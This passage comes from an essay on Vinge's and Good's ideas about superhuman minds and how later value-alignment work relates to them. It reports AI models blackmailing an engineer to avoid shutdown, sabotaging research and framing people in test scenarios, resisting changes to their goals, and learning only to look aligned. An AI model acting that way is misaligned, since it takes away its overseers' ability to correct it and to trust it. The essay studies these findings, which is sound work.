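Vinge does not connect immortality with the Meta-Golden Rule, but his question about fellow-feeling suggests a connection. On this interpretation, a mind that has grown enough is the superior of its earlier self. It has to decide whether to keep that self's promises, look after the people that self loved and preserve its memories, when all of these may now seem trivial. If it had kept an old copy of itself that could still run, the copy would be its inferior in the fullest sense.

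The payoff of Good's rule, which Vinge found so hard to articulate, is easier to state for a mind that expects to go on growing. Such a mind can be almost certain that it will have a superior, its own later self. That later self will have inherited its habits, so a habit of respecting earlier selves has some chance of being there when the present mind needs it. A human who is kind to rabbits can't count on any such causal link between how they treat their inferiors and how a superior will treat them. But a mind able to redesign itself could remove the habit, and a later self that found the old promises a nuisance would have a motive to do so.

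### Merging and the bandwidth of connection

Immortality changes a self over time, but merging would also make it unclear where the self ends at any one moment. Vinge expects strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidths (the amount of information sent each second), some far higher than those of speech or writing. Minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. He therefore suggests that bandwidth might mark where one self ends and another begins.

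Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared seventeen languages in 2019 and found that speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. Vinge thought a direct link to the brain at 100 bits a second might be feasible, because the brain could learn to use it even if surgeons did not choose the neurons precisely. He expected such a link to help stroke victims greatly. He thought plugging into the optic nerve might give 1 megabit a second, but would need an enormous web of exactly placed electrodes. The table shows how long each link, and a fast computer network, would take to send the contents of the 10^15-bit store.

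| Link | Bits per second | Time to send 10^15 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | about 800,000 years |
| Vinge's simple brain link | 100 | about 320,000 years |
| Vinge's optic link | 1,000,000 | about 32 years |
| Fast computer network | 10,000,000,000 | about 28 hours |

The simple link is only two or three times as fast as talking, so people who used it would probably still feel like two people. The optic link is about 25,000 times as fast as talking, yet two minds would still need decades to exchange everything they knew. Vinge's copying and merging would need much faster links, which would be far easier to make between minds that already ran on computers.

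Some evidence suggests that bandwidth matters to the unity of a mind. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the human brain, and surgeons have sometimes cut them to treat severe epilepsy. In experiments by Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, some of these patients could not name an object shown only to the right half of the brain, though they could pick it out by touch with their left hand. In daily life, however, they mostly acted like one person and thought of themselves as one. Bandwidth can't be enough on its own either, because someone watching a film receives millions of bits a second and does not merge with the film. A workable rule would at least have to require traffic in both directions and compare the links inside a mind with those leading out of it. Vinge does not discuss this or give a threshold.

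Good had a similar idea about what close communication can do. In his essay on the Chief Entities, he wrote that human consciousness is apparently a consequence of "close communication between many entities", and that people forget that "a neuron is an animal that lives in the head". He guessed that if telepathy were possible, the best life in the universe would by now be living in "integrated consciousness", but he admitted that the evidence for telepathy was weak. Vinge's version needs only fast networks, while Good's galactic version also needed signals faster than light, since ordinary ones would take thousands of years to cross between its parts.

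Good's comparison also shows why merging might not be good for those who merge. As far as anyone knows, neurons get nothing from a person's happiness, and they have no say in what the person does, including drinking alcohol that may harm them. Vinge admits that from one angle his best case closely resembles his worst, in which human-like minds survive as components of something larger.

Vinge gave his most hopeful account of merging in a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies in Hanson's debate. It begins with bacteria, which pass genes to one another across a very wide range of types, so that even a losing strain can contribute to later solutions. Corporations also compete mainly through knowledge, and what the losers know can outlast them. Vinge imagines a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, that compete in this way. Large minds form to work on hard problems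 and then break up into "smaller souls", some perhaps of human size. He thinks such a world need not be cruel, though it would still be frightening because it undermines the idea of a persistent self.

The comparison is comforting mainly to someone who cares more about knowledge than about whoever has it, because bacteria die in vast numbers while their genes survive. The 1993 essay likewise ends by promising that "much of what we value (knowledge, memory, thought) need never be lost", without including people in the list.

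Merging also removes the separate, ranked minds that the Meta-Golden Rule needs. This may be why the essay's last paragraph mentions the rule and the bandwidth criterion together. On this reading, bandwidth would determine which minds count as separate, and the rule would determine how to treat them. The rule would still apply to the terms on which a large mind takes in a small one, and again whenever part of the merged mind split off. But it would not protect a mind that counted as part of a larger one, because it only covers how to treat others.

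### Good, evil and the critics

Vinge claims that good and evil are the wrong frame for a world of merging minds, and this is convincing for some moral ideas. Promises, punishment and property all require someone who persists over time and is distinct from everyone else. If half of a criminal's mind has since merged with half of the victim's, it is hard to know whom to blame.

It is less convincing for cruelty, which needs only a mind that can suffer. Vinge keeps using such words himself. He hopes for benign treatment and less injustice, and in his 1996 essay he denies that the future must be cruel. If these words no longer applied, calling the outcome the best one would make no sense.

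In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson and others debated how much anyone could say about such a future. Hanson invited thirty-four people to comment, including Good. Thirteen did, but Good was not among them. Several objected to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson argued that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher minds at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured his own claim, but he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one, while everything beneath it supplied extraordinarily good intuition.

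This concession supports Vinge's hopes, because if superhuman minds were wholly unknowable, nobody could have any reason to expect kindness from them or to prefer one way of creating them to another. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. But by the end of the debate he complained that Vinge's concept seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his views about the timing and speed of these changes.

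Vinge also discussed unaltered humans in his replies to critics. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had suggested that those who went through the Singularity would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially need unaltered humans, which would leave the unaltered with little to bargain with. He was more encouraged by Michael Nielsen's comparison with bacteria, which live alongside humans without humans really dominating them. Superhuman minds might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. But Vinge worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in the places where people live.

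Vinge was also wary of his own optimism. He told the novelist David Brin that he suspected he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a Singularity enthusiast and later known for warning about AI, had argued that the Singularity was both good and close to inevitable. Vinge felt a strong urge to agree, then noticed that belief in a good and nearly inevitable outcome had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true.

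## How Vinge's hopes compare with later work on value alignment

Yudkowsky soon lost the confidence that Vinge had been tempted to share. In the early 2000s he decided that a superintelligence would be kind only if somebody worked out how to make it kind. He and others began to treat achieving the best outcome as an engineering problem. People now call this work value alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's goals and conduct agree with human values or with what is good.

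Later work on value alignment draws little directly from Vinge. Yudkowsky has written that reading Vinge at sixteen drew him to the subject. Bostrom cites Vinge's 1993 essay, but only for the idea that superintelligence might arrive suddenly. Other writers on machine ethics trace the idea of runaway machine intelligence to Good instead. The Meta-Golden Rule seems to have had no influence on any of them, even where their proposals resemble it.

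### Making kindness a goal

Vinge could not say why superhuman minds would be kind. In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), Bostrom answered that they would be kind if their makers gave them kindness as a final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. He recommended philanthropy as the top goal and thought that all humans and probably many animals should share in the benefits.

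Bostrom expected such a goal to last. A mind deciding whether to alter itself judges the change by its current goals, so one that wants people to do well would refuse to become one that doesn't. If he is right, a mind would keep its concern for weaker ones as it grew, provided that concern was a final goal and not just a habit. The same reasoning would also make mistakes in choosing the goal permanent. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which would resist any attempt to give it a better one.

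Someone still has to choose the goal, and Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) show how hard that is in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* with a story about a genie. The genie will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles people give it, exactly and forever. If they ask for maximum pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one blissful experience, much like Vinge's tape loop. If they ask for minimum suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If they ask it to satisfy human desires, it may find it easiest to rewire people to desire nothing except lying on the ground.

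The genie is a poor picture of today's language models because it takes every instruction literally, while they are fairly good at working out what people mean. But a machine can understand what people mean without having the goal of doing it. The story also supports the more modest point that philosophers have not yet produced a moral theory that anyone would want a very powerful agent to enforce to the letter.

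Muehlhauser and Helm recommend starting from what people would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky had already proposed such an approach in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows where it is should give him box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would then act where those improved wishes agreed.

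Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is close to Haley's metalaw, which requires the strong to treat others as those others wish, but CEV uses the wishes people would have if they were better informed. This partly answers the complaint that metalaw means giving in to any demand, because better-informed people might drop their worst demands. It also leaves the weaker party with very little recourse, because people can't easily check a machine's report of what they would have wanted.

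Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, objects to any ethics that one mind can work out alone. His "Rainbow Rule" is essentially Haley's metalaw, with the advice that the best way to find out what others want is to ask them. Cox expects an AI brought up on negotiation to look for results both sides could accept. He also admits that the Athenians negotiated with the people of Melos and told them that the strong take what they can. Negotiation helps the weak only if they have something to offer or the strong already care about them, so Cox's proposal still needs a source of goodwill.

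Giving a machine good goals partly avoids Vinge's objection that safe rules would weaken it, because a goal determines which result the machine pursues rather than forbidding some ways of getting it. Intelligence is as useful to a machine designed to help people flourish as to one designed to make paperclips. Competition is still a problem, because developers who take the time to get the goals right may finish behind those who don't, and buyers may prefer a machine that serves only them to one that serves everyone's interests.

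### Whether intelligence brings kindness

Bostrom thinks nobody should count on a sufficiently intelligent mind to find good goals on its own, though all this effort would matter less if one did. In his orthogonality thesis, published in 2012 and repeated in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and that skill doesn't determine the ends.

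Muehlhauser and Helm add that the word "intelligence" is misleading because people tend to associate it with other good traits. J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher, had suggested that machines might be more moral than humans, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this pattern may come from human brains and human societies, and so is little evidence about machines.

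Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues against Bostrom from premises that Bostrom accepts. Nobody can write a complicated goal into a machine in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. So a superintelligence would have to learn its final goals, and learning requires some standard of success. If that standard were a further goal, it would be the real final goal, and the machine would not have learned it. Petersen therefore proposes coherence as the standard, meaning a good fit among everything the machine believes and wants. On his view, learning goals this way amounts to reasoning about them, and that reasoning can bring in ethics.

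He then argues that coherence has to extend over time. His example comes from Parfit, who imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The philosopher Sharon Street named such a person Hortense and worked out how she would live. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic, but she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. She looks like two conflicting agents in one body. A coherent agent would avoid this conflict by making plans that its later self could accept.

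The difficult step is extending the argument from one's own later self to other people. Parfit thought the line between a person's earlier and later selves was blurred. If the line between different minds is as blurred, coherence might also require a mind to give weight to what others want.

But Hortense suffers for her incoherence because the conflict is within her, whereas a paperclip maximiser would be in conflict with humanity and could win. Petersen mentions a similar objection from Allan Gibbard, who thought that an emperor like Caligula could pursue the greatest possible suffering with perfect coherence. Petersen still believes that a superintelligence would hold further beliefs which, combined with coherence, would make it behave ethically. His claim is about what is likely and Bostrom's is about what is possible, so both could be right. In that case, building a superintelligence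 would still be risky.

Vinge hoped that a mind built from scratch might be more benign. That hope looks weaker given Bostrom's view, as Petersen summarizes it, that a machine without humanity's evolutionary history would also lack human needs such as companionship.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed copying evolution by building maternal instincts into AI. Speaking at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. This kindness doesn't need the payoff that Vinge found hard to state, since mothers don't look after babies in the hope that something greater will look after them.

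Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do this technically. The analogy is also limited because maternal care evolved mainly for a mother's own young, and the same instinct can make her dangerous to everyone else. Babies also grow up, while unaltered humans would remain dependent on the AI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and wanted AI that protects people's dignity and agency.

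### Training good values into existing models

Today's AI models have no animal ancestors, but they are not built from scratch in Vinge's sense, because companies train them on enormous amounts of human writing. Anthropic then tries to give its Claude models a particular character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends, and the company uses it in training. Its listed authors include several Claude models. According to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), an earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails, while the new one relies more on judging each situation. A commentary in Lawfare interprets the new constitution as an attempt to build a person.

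There is some evidence about whether this works. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different ways of training such behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They tested whether it would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame people for crimes. The table gives its average rate of misbehaviour and the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

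| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone taught the model little, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons worked much better. The advice examples, in which the AI faces no temptation, worked best for their size. The most important step in preparing them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. When the researchers left this out, the rate was 19%.

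Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader audits. A developer who trained this way could produce a model that passes the test but still has the underlying fault. The model trained on the advice examples did better on those audits as well.

Another experiment began earlier in training, with documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. These cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers suspected that models fall back on what they have read about how AIs behave, much of it science fiction. In a similar test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which supports this explanation. Vinge may have contributed to the problem, since *A Fire Upon the Deep* is about a malevolent superhuman mind that destroys whole civilisations.

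The blackmail test is also relevant to the Meta-Golden Rule because it briefly makes the model the stronger party. The model has information about an engineer's affair that it could use to stop him from wiping the system. In a transcript from after the advice training, the model concludes that the company's new leaders have the right to change direction, and that they should shut down an AI willing to blackmail people to survive. Training can therefore produce restraint even when restraint doesn't benefit the model. It is much less certain that this restraint would survive in a far more powerful mind. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on small and mid-sized models, and they acknowledge that their tests could miss other dangerous behaviour.

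Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made a similar distinction between present and future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he thought he would probably choose the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of Claude 3 Opus over that of a median human, but he was still very worried about alignment in the future.

A later judgement from inside the company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, now also investigates real misconduct, such as attacks by Claude and other systems on people's computers. The team also worries that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos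 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. If this continues, it will be harder to tell a model that has good values from one that has learned to appear to have them.

### When people are the superiors

Vinge assumed that humans would be the inferiors, but for now they decide what happens to AI systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about this in "Gentleness and the Artificial Other" (2024). His examples include Timothy Treadwell, who spent his summers among Alaskan grizzly bears until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith wants people to be gentle with AIs that might turn out to matter morally, but he doesn't assume that gentleness will make the AIs safe. In "Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic" (2025), he announced that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character, and he became a lead author of the constitution.

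Anthropic started a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August, it gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November, it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Nobody knows whether these systems have good or bad experiences, and Anthropic chose such measures partly because they are cheap.

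Treating AI models kindly requires little of people, which strengthens the prudential case for it, especially since later systems may learn from records of how people treated earlier ones. The possibility that the models can suffer is still a better reason for kindness, because developers who want kind successors can train them to be kind rather than rely on those records.

Training might also produce a mind that does not object to its own shutdown, and the Meta-Golden Rule gives little protection against such a mind. The model in the blackmail transcript is probably not one, because it accepted the company's legitimate decision but never treated shutdown as unimportant.

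### Real and apparent mastery

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep real control. Vinge had suggested giving unaltered humans only the appearance of control.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The account relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's discussions. Supporters compare the handover to self-driving cars, arguing that people have little reason to keep driving once there is good evidence that the machine is safer. Mills also described an old Anthropic slide that called the company's vision a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Vinge had also imagined benevolent gods, but he didn't believe they could be confined.

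Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both spoke against a handover. Elon Musk repeated his long-held view that people will become like pet Labradors. That is kinder than most of Vinge's comparisons with animals, but it still implies that people would be owned.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes even where giving up self-determination would be more efficient. He also accused rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products.

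His distinction is clear for a car and a parliament, but less clear for many cases in between. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, using judgement that could derive from human values. Such a system would be completing a task, but also doing a large part of what governments do.

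People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People might go on voting and signing documents after they had stopped understanding the systems they were supposed to run. They would have Vinge's appearance of mastery, although nobody had set out to deceive them.

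Both sides in the dispute write as though people will be able to choose. Vinge thought competition would leave them no choice, and one of Amodei's examples supports Vinge's view. According to Mills, Amodei argued in February 2026 that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.
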